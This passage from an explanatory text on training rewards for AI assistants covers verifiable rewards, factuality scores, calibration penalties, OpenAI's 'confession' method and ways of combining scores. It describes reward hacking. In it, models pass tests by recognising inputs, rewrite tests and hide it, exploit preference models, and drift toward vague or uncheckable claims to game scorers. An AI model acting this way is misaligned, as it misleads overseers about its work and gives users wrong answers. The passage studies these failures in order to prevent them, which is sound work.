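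A verifiable reward depends only on the final answer or the test results, so a solution that makes two mistakes and reaches the right number by luck gets full marks. A program can pass its tests by recognising the inputs and printing the expected outputs. Ordinary bugs can also go undetected if the tests don't cover them. Elasky and colleagues' study took its programming problems from a revised benchmark, whose makers had generated new tests partly because the old ones accepted too many wrong programs.

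Kenton and colleagues found a larger gap between rewards on training problems and on new problems when the model was trained on known answers than when it was trained with an AI judge. Some of what the model learned was evidently specific to the training set. But training on known answers still gave the best accuracy on new problems. The gap is a reason to test models on problems they weren't trained on, but it doesn't justify preferring the judge.

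The larger limitation is that most requests have no answer key. No program can check whether an assistant was right to advise a tenant to withhold her rent. Kenton and colleagues cite summarising long documents, open-ended research and difficult trade-offs as examples of work without an answer key. Training a model to be correct in maths might also make it more careful about housing law, but a maths score can't show whether it has. Christiano wanted researchers to study this sort of generalisation.

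### Scoring facts and confidence

Automatic factuality scores extend checking to ordinary prose. One program splits an answer into claims, another searches for evidence on each, and the score is the share of claims that the evidence supports. These scores can cover far more questions than an answer key, but their accuracy depends on the sources. GopherCite's answer about Red Bull would pass if the checker accepted the slogan as evidence.

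Some true claims have no passage that supports them. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher." A checker would need quotations covering every president's occupations to confirm it.

A simple factuality score also rewards saying less. If the checker finds support for eight of the ten claims in an answer to the tenant, the answer scores 80%. An answer that says only "Landlords have legal duties" scores 100%. Developers can add points for each supported claim, but then a long list of irrelevant facts scores well.

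To teach an assistant when to abstain, developers can turn the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks into a training reward. If a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer costs $c$ points, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p-c(1-p)=p(1+c)-c$ on average. Answering therefore pays only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
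|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 19 | 95% |

A developer can set a low penalty for pub-quiz questions and a high one for medicine doses, which isn't possible with ordinary preference labels.

The rule teaches a model whether to answer but not how sure to sound. To teach that too, developers can ask the model to state its confidence $q$ and apply the same squared-error penalty that encourages an AI judge to report the true share of preferences. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average penalty is $p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$, which is smallest when $q=p$.

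If this penalty were used alone, the model could avoid it by giving an absurd answer and saying it is 0% confident. The average penalty at $q=p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when the answer is certain to be wrong. Adding one point for a right answer fixes this, because the average reward becomes $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. The model then does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and honestly stating how likely that is.

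These rules can supervise calibration, which is part of honesty, but they require a key of correct answers. If the people who wrote the key shared a misconception, the model scores best by predicting that the key will contain it. The rules don't cover other kinds of honesty, such as whether the assistant ran the search it claims to have run.

### Confessions with their own reward

In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to reward honesty separately from the quality of an answer. After its main answer, the model writes a "confession" that reports how well it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score has no effect on the reward for the main answer.

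Suppose a model makes a program pass by rewriting one of the tests. If admitting this lowered the reward for the program, training would teach the model to hide it. If honesty is rewarded separately, the model can earn that reward by admitting what it did, without losing any reward for the program. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and reported that the model often confessed to faults its main answer had concealed, and that training made its confessions modestly more honest.

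The method depends on honest confession being the easiest way to satisfy the judge, which is plausible when the judge can find the altered test. If the judge can't find it, a confession that omits it may score just as well, and training could produce a model that admits only what a judge would notice. This is the same problem as with the two reporters, except that here the model is reporting on its own conduct.

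A confession also can't reveal a mistake the model hasn't detected. If the model has wrongly classed a dose as safe, it can truthfully report that it did its best. The confession's score doesn't affect the main answer's reward, so it doesn't directly stop the model from altering tests, and someone has to read the confession and act on it.

### Adding scores together

One way to combine several signals is to use different ones for different requests, as DeepSeek did in the last stage of training R1. DeepSeek added the preference models only near the end of that stage, because R1 learned to exploit them when it trained on them for longer.

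This arrangement avoids weighing a helpfulness score against an accuracy score on the same answer. But the same network learns from both kinds of request, so if preference labels reward confident guesses about housing law, it could also start guessing confidently on questions where accuracy is easier to check.

Other developers score every answer in several ways and add the results. For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues added a preference score to a score for following rules. When the chatbot was trained on the preference score alone, people liked its replies much more, but it also broke more rules. With both scores, it broke fewer rules and people still clearly preferred it to the original chatbot. The two scores partly conflicted because many of the people who supplied preferences had never done the rule task and may have unknowingly picked replies that broke the rules.

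When the accuracy score is added to the helpfulness score, a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh a loss of accuracy. Suppose a confident answer with the wrong dose has a helpfulness score of 3.0, and a plain answer with the right dose has 2.2. The accuracy score is 1 for a right dose and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the effect of giving accuracy different weights if the assistant starts by giving each answer half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1.

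| Weight on accuracy | Total for the wrong answer | Total for the right answer | Trained assistant gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 5% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 88% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.2 | Almost always |

A high weight on accuracy can favour vague answers. Suppose accuracy is now the share of claims that a checker can support. A detailed letter to the landlord with one small error in four claims might score 3.0 for helpfulness and 0.75 for accuracy. A vague letter with no errors might score 2.6 and 1. With a weight of 2 on accuracy, the vague letter gets the higher total, 4.6 against 4.5. No single weight suits both cases, because an error about a dose matters far more than an error about the date of a phone call.

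Accuracy can't rise above 1, but a preference model's score has no upper limit. If accuracy has a weight of 2, a wrong answer beats the right one whenever it scores more than two points higher on apparent helpfulness, and over-optimisation can easily produce a gap that large. In OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, one reward may have overwhelmed another.

Even putting scores on a common scale can change their weights. Before adding scores together, Glaese and colleagues subtracted each score's recent average and divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the score varies. Suppose a reply scores 1 for following a rule and 0 for breaking it. If half of all replies break the rule, the standard deviation is 0.5, and breaking the rule lowers a reply's score by two points on the new scale. If only 1% break it, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and the penalty is about ten points.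 The penalty grows fivefold as the chatbot improves, although nobody has decided that the rule matters more.

Multiplying scores makes it harder for success on one to hide failure on another. When Sparrow chose among finished replies, it multiplied a preference score by the geometric mean of the estimated probabilities that the reply followed each rule. Suppose a reply certainly follows 22 rules and has a 1% chance of following the last. The ordinary average of the 23 probabilities is 0.96, so the likely violation barely lowers it. The geometric mean is 0.82, and it approaches zero as the violation becomes certain.

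A stricter method counts helpfulness only if an answer passes an accuracy check, much as some projects tell labellers to use style only to break ties between equally correct answers. Charm then can't make up for a wrong dose. But every error in the check does serious harm, because a correct answer that is wrongly rejected gets no credit for being helpful. Where there is nothing to check against, the reward depends only on helpfulness, and an assistant can raise it by making its doubtful claims about matters that the checker can't look up.
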